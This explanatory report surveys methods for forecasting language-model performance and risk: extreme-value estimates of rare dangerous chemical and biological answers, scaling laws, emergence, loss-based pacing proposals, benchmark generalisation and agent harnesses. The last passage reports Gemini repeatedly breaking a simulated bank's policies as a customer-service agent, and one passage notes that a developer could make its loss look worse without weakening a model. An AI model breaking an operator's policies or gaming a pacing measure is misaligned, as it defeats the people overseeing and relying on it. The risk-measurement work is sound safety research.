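| Number of queries, *n* | Elicitation probability | As a power of ten |
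|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | −2.67 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | −1.78 |

A test with 1,000 queries supplies the first two rows. Between them, the number of queries rises tenfold and the exponent shrinks by a third. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase will also shrink the exponent by a third. The developer can then forecast that a deployment with 100,000 queries will probably include a query with about a 1-in-60 chance of getting a dangerous answer, even if the test produced no dangerous answers.

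In practice the method uses the ten riskiest queries in the test instead of two points. It converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), and fits a straight line

log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*

where 1/*n* is the share of queries with a score of at least *ψ*. The line gives the expected top score for any larger *n*. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for rare floods and storms, which shows that the highest values of many different distributions follow similar patterns.

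The total risk depends on low-risk queries as well as the riskiest one. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 10%. Jones and colleagues calculate the total risk by combining the probabilities measured in the test with those from the line.

They tested the method on two Claude models and the base models behind them, using requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write 100,000 requests. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments they measured the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of full answers.

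In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk, compared with 72% in forecasts of the single riskiest query. Forecasts of the riskiest query missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some were far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores missed by an average of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

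Accuracy within a factor of ten is too coarse for an invoice budget, but it is useful for forecasting rare dangers. A developer who learns that a failure is likely to occur between one and a hundred times in the first week has reason to fix it before release. Still, the forecast depends heavily on ten queries, and a different sample could give a different line. The forecast also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in deployment, which would no longer be true if attackers changed their methods after seeing the model refuse.

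*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method that can estimate very small risks from any given query with far fewer samples than direct sampling would need. The method steers a copy of the model towards the harmful behaviour, so that harmful answers turn up often, and then weights each answer to correct for the steering. Both methods suit developers better than customers, who often can't steer a model or see the probabilities behind its answers.

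### Forecasts without an answer key

A firm may have plenty of real inputs but no correct answers to score a model's results against. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* examined whether a model's behaviour on such inputs can show how well it performs. The researchers took 31 tables of data from areas such as medicine, finance and transport. They turned each row into text and asked a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether a hospital would readmit a diabetic patient within 30 days. By asking about other columns too, they created 316 tasks. They knew the answers but did not use them when calculating the possible warning signs of poor performance.

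The best sign of how well a model would do on a task was how much its probabilities varied from row to row. A model that gives nearly every patient a 30% chance of readmission probably can't tell the patients apart. On the 31 main tasks, this spread accounted for 60.5% of the variation in GPT-4o's AUROC and 27% of the variation for a small Llama model. GPT-4o-mini's average AUROC was 0.72 overall, but 0.84 on tasks where its probabilities had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, which means that most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

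Asking the models to predict their own performance from a description of the task worked less well. GPT-4o's predictions had some value, but those of the three weaker models had almost none.

Testing a model on related questions with known answers also worked poorly, which counts against replacing a trial with a similar task. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in AUROC was between tables, and 81% was between questions about the same table. Some of the variation within tables arose because certain columns are hard for any method to predict. When the researchers divided the model's AUROC by that of a conventional program trained on the correct answers, the share between tables rose to 53%. So models seem to be better at some subjects than others, relative to what is possible. But a hospital needs to know how good the predictions will be in absolute terms, and a model can do well relative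 to the conventional program on a question that both predict badly.

The spread doesn't guarantee success either, since a model can be confidently wrong. There were large exceptions to the pattern, the four models are old, and the tasks are all yes-or-no predictions. The researchers recommend using the signs only to choose which tasks are worth testing properly.

### Drift, updates and slow results

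A trial tests the system on past work, but the firm needs to know how it will perform on future work. A new supplier may send invoices in another format, or staff may start giving the system harder documents because it handles the easy ones well. Collecting inputs from real users in a small release helps, but Jones and colleagues point out that it can't account for later changes.

The system can change too. Grynets and colleagues set rules for which parts of their method to repeat when it does. Under these rules, a new model must be run on the existing applications. Old results are no longer comparable after a change to the prompt or the version of the data, and if a model hosted by someone else changes, the original plan must be rerun. But a small rerun may miss a serious decline. If the true success rate falls from 90% to 80%, two trials, each on a different set of 100 invoices, will fail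 to show a clear difference about half the time.

Larger trials cost more, mostly because someone has to work out the right answers. If an accountant needs five minutes to check an invoice, 300 invoices take 25 hours and 3,000 take 250. Using another AI model as the judge is faster but adds errors. In the database tests by Grynets and colleagues, an AI judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of the items when asked again, even at the setting meant to make its answers most repeatable.

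Some work, such as a business strategy, cannot be judged quickly, however much it is checked. By the time a firm learns whether the strategy was good, it will probably have replaced the model that wrote it.

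## Whether task scores can be forecast before a model is trained

Trials and forecasts from benchmark scores or task demands all need a finished model. A developer deciding whether to pay for a large training run has only its plans and the results of smaller models. It can use these to forecast quite accurately how well the new model will predict text, but it is much harder to forecast what the model will be able to do.

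### From computing power to loss, and from loss to a score

Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A token given a probability of 50% contributes 0.69 and one given 10% contributes 2.3, so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so loss is also called "log-perplexity".

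The first step of the forecast goes from the planned training run to the loss. The usual formula is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain however large both became. Developers find *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β by fitting the formula to small training runs. The computing power needed, *C*, is about 6*ND*, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more data. With the best choice, the formula becomes

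*L* = *E* + *K* × *C*^(−αβ/(α + β))

where *K* is another constant. If α and β are both 0.3, the exponent is −0.15, and ten times as much computing power reduces the part of the loss above *E* by 29%.

The second step goes from the loss to a test score. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, use an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

score = *g* + (1 − *g*)/(1 + e^(−*k*(*L*₀ − *L*)))

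Here *g* is the score from guessing, *L*₀ is the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and *k* sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose *E* is 1.5 and a developer's smallest run reaches a loss of 2.50. Runs with 10 and 100 times as much computing power reach 2.21 and 2.00, which matches the formula with an exponent of −0.15. The formula forecasts a loss of 1.75 for a run with 10,000 times as much computing power as the smallest. The developer then fits the second curve to the small models' scores on a test with four options per question. The table shows three possible fits.

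| Computing power | Loss | *k* = 6, *L*₀ = 1.80 | *k* = 8, *L*₀ = 1.85 | *k* = 10, *L*₀ = 1.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 2.21 | 31% | 29% | 28% |
| 100 | 2.00 | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.75 | 68% | 77% | 84% |

If the test has 300 questions, a score of 29% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the small runs can't show which curve is right. But the three curves' forecasts for the large model differ by 16 points, even though all three use the same loss. An error of 0.02 in the loss would change the middle forecast by less than 3 points. The second step is the weak one here because small models score close to guessing, and those scores are little help in predicting how fast scores will rise later.

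The first step can also fail. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the loss formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they had searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate. When they tried four combinations of settings at each scale, they saw no pattern. With 64, the pattern was clear but imprecise, and the formula was accurate only with 256. Small models are more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so a careless search makes some of them perform worse than they could, which distorts the fitted curve.

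The same paper also gives the best reason for using loss to forecast task scores. It relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models pretrained on the same data have equal capabilities when their loss is equal, even if their size and design differ. A developer that keeps its data fixed can therefore treat loss as a summary of everything else about the run. But the developer still can't tell from this which capabilities go with a loss that no model has reached.

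### Sudden jumps and how tests are scored

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. It also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups based on how well smaller models did on them. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

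The result is less impressive because it leaves out the hardest problems. If small models never solve a problem, developers have no success rate to extrapolate from, and these are the problems they would most like to forecast.

The report also describes a task on which extrapolation would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 got almost every question right.

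*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many examples of sudden improvement as models grew larger. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In multi-digit arithmetic, for example, scores stayed near zero across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

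Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates most of these jumps. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as right only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, and the errors are independent, the chance of a fully right answer goes from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%, so gradual improvement looks like a sudden jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps mostly disappeared.

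All-or-nothing scoring is a good explanation for many sudden jumps in task scores, but it helps less with forecasting them. An invoice total with one wrong digit is still wrong, so a firm cares about the share of fully right answers, which is the score that jumps. A developer can forecast per-token accuracy, which changes more smoothly, and convert it to that score, but the conversion magnifies errors. If the forecast is 90% per token and the true figure is between 88% and 92%, the share of ten-token answers that are fully right could be anything from 28% to 43%.

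Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* These tests usually count an answer as right if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other option. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the most probable wrong option 1%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. A larger model gives them 6% and 8%. The correct option is now three times as probable, which would lower the loss, but the test counts the larger model's answer as wrong.

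To forecast the score, a developer therefore has to predict both how much probability the correct option will gain and how probability will shift among particular wrong options. Across five families of models and 12 tests, the researchers found that each stage of calculating the score weakened its link with computing power. The link was strong for the log-probability of the correct option, weaker after comparison with the other options, and weakest once each answer was marked right or wrong. A developer can forecast an earlier stage somewhat more reliably, but buyers see the final score, which is based on right-or-wrong marks.

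### How often the trend is regular

Some jumps in scores remain when the scoring method changes, and trends can be irregular in other ways too. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of various sizes on several collections of text. On 18 of the tasks (39%), scores followed a simple curve as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extrapolate.

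Small changes in the experiment could also change the pattern. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study by different researchers, and three showed clearly different trends there. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in the first study but improved regularly in the second, which gave a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend because its models' losses were too similar. The first study covered a wider range of losses, which made the trend visible.

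The BoolQ result is a reason not to read the 39% as the share of forecasts that would have succeeded. Some apparently irregular tasks might look regular over a wider range of models, and a regular trend may still break beyond the range tested. The figure also comes from one set of fairly small models. Still, the figure means a developer can't assume that scores on a new task will follow a regular trend just because loss is falling smoothly.

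The text used to measure loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with others trained on RedPajama, a more mixed collection. When they measured loss on web pages, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than C4 models with the same loss, but when they measured it on computer code, the C4 models did better.

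### Closer substitutes for a task

These irregularities have led researchers to look for a measure that tracks task performance more closely than average loss does. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) reduced the existing benchmark scores of many public models to a few capability measures, much as BenchPress later did. Within each model family, these measures rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power. An S-shaped curve then related the measures to the score on a new task.

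One forecasting method uses data from models that other people have already trained. Model families differ in how much capability they get from the same computing power, but the method assumes that capability relates to task performance in the same way for all of them. When Ruan and colleagues combined data across families, they found that several abilities thought to emerge suddenly followed smooth curves, partly because the additional models filled in the gaps before and after each apparent jump. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler benchmarks. To forecast an unbuilt model, a developer has to assume that its family's trend between computing power and capability will continue, but a new training method could change that trend.

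Ge and colleagues think the problem with loss is that it weights every token equally. Suppose a worked solution has 90 routine tokens and 10 that depend on the reasoning. One model has a loss of 0.9 on the routine tokens and 1.9 on the reasoning tokens, while a second has a loss of 1.0 on both. Both average 1.0, but the first model gives the reasoning tokens a typical probability of 15%, compared with 37% for the second. The second will probably do better on a reasoning test.

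Training data can create such differences. The researchers trained two series of models with the same design and the same sources of text, but mixed the sources in different proportions. With equal computing power, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. A forecast based on computing power alone would have given both series the same scores.

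The proposed solution, called a capability salience vector, gives each token its own weight. A small language model produces weights for the tokens in 550 sample texts. The method calculates each tested model's weighted loss, fits an S-shaped curve from weighted loss to test scores, adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, and repeats the process. In a worked solution to a problem about people swapping coloured balls, the weights ended up highest on tokens that a reader could predict only by keeping track of the swaps.

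The researchers fitted the weights on smaller open models and tested them on larger ones. They reported mean squared errors; the figures below are the square roots of those errors, in percentage points.

| Test | Error with average loss | Error with weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 15.5 | 3.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 24.1 | 4.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.3 | 8.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 5.6 | 6.7 |
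| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 16.3 | 6.1 |
| CMMLU (knowledge, in Chinese) | 16.4 | 5.8 |

The weights helped a great deal on five of the six tests and hurt slightly on HellaSwag. But the larger models already existed, and the researchers measured their loss on the sample texts directly. Someone forecasting before training would have to predict that weighted loss first, which adds another source of error. A second experiment, closer to a developer's situation, used the early stages of two training runs to help predict scores later in the runs, with a typical error of about one point. That would help a developer decide whether to continue a run it has already started paying for.

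Scores on reasoning tasks are especially hard to forecast from small models, which mostly fail these tasks. Koh, Suh and colleagues (2026) address this in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*. They measure how well a small model predicts solutions written by a leading model, rather than whether it can solve the problems itself, and give more weight to the tokens that matter most to the task. With this measure, models with at most a billion parameters could rank training datasets for larger models using less than a hundredth of the compute required by the best earlier method. Ranking datasets is easier than forecasting a score because it only requires knowing which dataset is better.

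### Pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use pretraining loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. OpenAI also published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70.

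That is a very vague forecast from loss to capability, since it doesn't identify the capabilities. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) includes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. It also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A forecast of GPT-5.2's abilities based on its loss and GPT-4's abilities would have badly underestimated them.

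It is also hard to predict when models will reach a given loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the figures, estimates that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the recent rate and more than three years at the earlier one. Estimates of the speed-up range from four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

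Whether the change will continue depends on its cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent fall is partly catch-up and should slow down. The scaling formula can't be used to test this, because it relates loss to model size and data, while METR's trend relates it to dates. Better training methods and higher spending would both make METR's trend steeper.

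Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, whose 2020 work helped to establish scaling laws, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. His main objection is that loss doesn't capture the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows, which trains the model to solve problems and write code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, yet scored 137 against o3's 149.

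Kaplan also objects that limits on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry greater risks of misaligned behaviour, and that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. This second objection also affects forecasting. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that could never produce the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Ordinary differences in data and in how models divide text into tokens have milder effects of the same kind, so a curve fitted to one developer's losses may be wrong for another's.

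METR researchers have suggested why the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss did not produce a matching jump in general capability scores. As Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports, they think models also differ in how well they use long sequences of output tokens, for example to reason before answering. This skill raises benchmark scores, but loss on a fixed text doesn't measure it. Scores could therefore have kept rising while loss was flat, and need not have risen faster when loss began to fall faster. METR presents this as a possible explanation and has not yet tested it.

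A forecaster can try to allow for progress after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov examined 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A formula using only the loss after pretraining and the release date accounted for 90% of the variance in their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With loss held constant, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. The results changed little whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which partly answers the worry that OpenAI's use of its own code distorts its trend.

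The 90% measures how well the formula fits the models used to derive it, so forecasts for new models would probably be less accurate. The yearly allowance also assumes that training after pretraining improves at a steady rate. All 19 models could already reason at length, so they provide no evidence of how introducing such a method affects scores. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. The full version of o1 came out in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o, so an allowance of 6.9 points a year would have predicted a gain of about four points, if the two scales are comparable.

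## Whether forecasts from benchmarks hold for unfamiliar tasks and real work

Benchmark scores predict other benchmark scores well, but a firm wants to know how a system will do on the firm's own work, which may be unlike any benchmark. Whether a forecast holds for that work depends partly on why models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI offers two possible reasons why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can improve performance only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many separate abilities, and work on one does not improve the others. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers train for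 all of them at once.

The two explanations predict much the same scores on tasks that developers train for, but different scores on tasks that nobody trained for. Suppose three models average 40%, 60% and 80% across many benchmarks, and a firm tries them on stock records that its warehouse staff write in a private shorthand. If the deep explanation is right, the models should rank in the same order as on most other tests. If the contingent explanation is right, the averages don't predict the scores, and all three models might get 10%. The averages are a safer guide to how well the models enter invoices, because so many firms need this done that developers have probably trained for it.

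An AI system's skill at one task sometimes carries over to others and sometimes doesn't. DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Burnham sees a little evidence for the contingent explanation in "Claudiness", the second pattern in Epoch AI's table of scores. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, because they would need such data less if every skill improved together. But training on that data might still carry over to other tasks.

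A direct test would check whether scores on a benchmark that measures something unusual follow general capability. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual. Benchmarks on which the leading models do badly also get more attention, which would bias any collection of unusual benchmarks.

If the contingent explanation is mostly right, models will keep improving at all kinds of tasks only while developers can afford to train for all of them. Forecasters should then hesitate to extend the general trend to tasks with too few customers to be worth a developer's effort.

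### What happens when every model gets the same preparation

One family of models may seem better than another only because its developer trained it more on the kind of task in the test. Researchers can't easily find a task that no model has trained for, but with open models they can give every model the same relevant training before testing. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed this method, and when they used it, sudden jumps in ability largely vanished, including some that the choice of scoring rule does not explain.

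Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They first tested each model as released. Then they trained a separate copy of it for each benchmark, using that benchmark's training questions, and tested the resulting 1,464 copies.

They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on 76% of pairs of models before the training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had been an outlier, but its average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

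The main component's share of the variance in scores also rose, from 70% to 86%. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, it rose from 74% to 93%. The range of models was the same before and after, so it can't account for these increases.

Both explanations are therefore partly right. Unequal preparation caused much of the disagreement between benchmarks, which fits the contingent explanation. But once every model had practised, one factor accounted for most of the remaining differences, and models trained with more computing power scored higher on that factor, as the deep explanation would suggest.

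The same experiment helps explain why pretraining loss is an uneven guide to task scores. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text written in 2025, after their release. Rankings by this measure agreed only moderately with benchmark rankings before the extra training (τ = 0.48) but much better after it (0.74). Loss before the extra training was a good guide to benchmark rankings after it for models that had only been pretrained (0.78), but a weaker one for models that had also learned to follow instructions (0.51).

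A firm that plans to train a model on its own records can therefore put more trust in general rankings than a firm that will use one as released. Few firms can train the leading models this way, since some commercial developers don't make it easy for customers. The largest model in the experiment had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and most of the tests were multiple-choice. A firm also can't learn from rankings how many errors to expect, even from the best model.

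It is also unclear what the result implies for the warehouse shorthand, for which all models are equally prepared only because none has prepared at all. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) comes a little closer to that situation. It used a form of reinforcement learning that requires no training data to make model rankings on two mathematics tests agree. This suggests that models may differ more in their familiarity with a type of question than in the skills needed to answer it.

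Developers can also make a model broad or narrow through their choice of pretraining text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the most similar ones. Targeting a single benchmark produced a specialist model, while targeting a varied set produced a generalist. High scores on many benchmarks may therefore reflect a developer's choice of targets, although the paper suggests that varied targets give a model broadly useful abilities.

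### Changes in the general factor

If general capability depends partly on what developers choose to train for, it may change as their methods change. Krakauer found signs of this on four benchmarks, where general capability's share of the variance fell from 92% in one group of models to 80% in models released later and 64% in models released later still. But when Krakauer added models to a single pool in order of release, the share never fell below 90%.

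The pooled figure stays high because it mostly reflects the difference between old, weak models and new, strong ones. A buyer chooses among current models, so the figures for separate periods are more relevant, but each is based on only four to eight models.

Krakauer also removed the general factor from scores on five benchmarks and correlated what remained. The ten correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative, which Krakauer takes as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one. But arithmetic would produce most of that average whatever the models were like. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general factor, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. Five sets of numbers that always sum to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of −0.25.

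After removing the general factor, Krakauer found a correlation of 0.92 between competition mathematics and graduate science among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 0.13 among models from the following six months. If larger samples confirm this, forecasters can't assume that two skills correlated in one generation of models will stay correlated in the next.

### Models unlike earlier ones

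A new model may also differ from its predecessors by being much better. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested how this affects forecasts. Eleven methods estimated a model's score on a whole benchmark from its results on 50 of the questions. The methods could also use other models' results on every question. This is an easier problem than BenchPress's because the 50 questions come from the benchmark being predicted.

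They ran the test on 19 benchmarks in two ways. In one, the methods learned from some models and predicted others, with both groups chosen at random. In the other, the methods learned from the weakest half of the models and predicted the top 30%. The table shows the average errors of four methods in percentage points.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
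|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Low-rank completion | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Corrected sample average | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression was the best method for similar models, but for stronger ones its error was almost three times that of a plain average. Low-rank completion, which rests on the same assumption as BenchPress, did even worse. One likely reason is that every weak model fails some of the same questions. The regression then can't estimate how right answers to those questions relate to the total score, so a strong model's successes on them don't affect its prediction.

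The corrected average avoids this problem because it uses other models only to estimate whether the sample was unusually easy or hard. Suppose a new model gets 90% of the 50 questions right, but the method predicts that it will score six points lower on the untested questions. On a large benchmark, the estimate drops to about 84%. If the other models don't help predict the new model's results, the method is about as accurate as a plain average.

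The test is harder than most real forecasts, since a new release is usually closer to its predecessors than the top 30% of models are to the bottom half. BenchPress did better when Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested it on new releases. But Zhang and colleagues also found that errors grew as models became less similar to the ones the method had learned from, counting models as similar if they tend to get the same questions right. Even among similar models, no method beat a plain average over twice as many questions. A firm that can run another 50 trials may therefore not need a sophisticated forecast.

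ADeLe has a related weakness with new kinds of task, since its forecasts were less accurate on unseen benchmarks.

### Agents and their harnesses

Most of these results are for models that answer questions, not for agents that use tools over many steps. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. They ran each model in two harnesses: Terminus-2, which works with any model, and one from the model's own developer, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. They repeated every combination three times, which cost over $300,000 in total.

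As with BenchPress, a single capability factor explained most of the variation in scores, and the harness added one more factor. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, Shi and colleagues estimated a difference of 45 points between the best and worst models and 9 points between the best and worst harnesses.

That comparison makes the harness look less important than it would be to most buyers. The eight models ranged from the tiny GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, whereas a buyer is usually choosing among a few strong ones. The researchers also selected 82 hard tasks from the collection, called Harbor-Index, and ran nine models on them, most of them newer, once with each harness. The results for five of these models were:

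| Model | Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.7% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.4% | 11.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6.1% | 8.5% |

GPT-5.5 came first when each model used its developer's harness, but with Terminus-2 instead of Codex it scored slightly below Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. GLM and Kimi, open models from Chinese developers, did slightly worse in Claude Code than in Terminus-2. A harness that helps one model may therefore not help another. The differences are small in absolute terms (GPT-5.5 solved 23 tasks with Codex and 16 with Terminus-2), and some could be due to luck.

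Part of the harness effect is easy to predict. Terminus-2 has no built-in tools for images or web searches, and agents using it ran out of time on 42% of tasks, compared with 26% with the other harnesses on the same tasks. A buyer can check whether a harness has the tools a job requires before testing any model in it.

Many of the 54 benchmarks ranked the agents in much the same order. The researchers picked 12, and each of the other 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of them. But benchmarks of specialised skills, such as FinanceAgent for finance and LabBench for biology research, were hard to predict from the rest, however easy or difficult the benchmark was. This suggests that firms with specialised work will find it harder to forecast performance from other benchmarks, although the finding comes from only eight models.

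### From basic abilities to behaviour on the job

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, tested more directly whether ordinary benchmarks predict how agents behave. They gave each of 15 models, from eight families, seven scores for basic abilities such as reasoning, use of knowledge, and recognising its own mistakes. Each model then acted as a customer-service agent for a simulated bank in about 97 conversations, where it had to check identities, ask for confirmation and follow the bank's policies.

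An automated process rated seven parts of each agent's work, including planning, choosing actions, recovering from errors, and knowing when to stop. These ratings make up the agent's operation profile. The researchers then left out one model family at a time, fitted a formula to the other families, and used it to predict the results of the models they had left out. This kept results from one Claude model, for example, from being used to predict another's.

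Basic abilities helped a little with prediction. The average error for the overall operation score was 4.5 points, compared with 5.9 when predicting the average of the other families' models. The scores ranged from 50 to 73. Planning and choosing actions were the easiest parts to predict, and recovering from errors and knowing when to stop were the hardest.

The researchers also predicted how well each model completed the bank's tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100:

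| Information used | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other families' models | 8.5 | – |
| Basic abilities | 6.9 | 0.42 |
| Operation profile | 4.8 | 0.69 |
| Both | 4.6 | 0.78 |

Only the first two rows are forecasts that a bank could make before a trial. The operation profiles come from the same conversations as the task results, so they help explain success more than they predict it. Even the second row may make the forecasts look slightly more accurate than they are, because the researchers chose the formula's setting after trying several on these same models. With 15 models, the researchers had only 12 to 14 examples for estimating the effects of seven abilities in each formula.

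The formula's largest error was for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Based on the model's basic abilities, it predicted an overall operation score of 68.5, the highest of its predictions for the 15 models. Gemini scored 54.8, the second lowest actual score. To look into such differences, Guo and colleagues had Gemini, GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 continue saved conversations from the same points. Gemini broke the bank's policies repeatedly, GLM less often, and Claude only occasionally. Adding an instruction to check the requirements before acting did not change that order.

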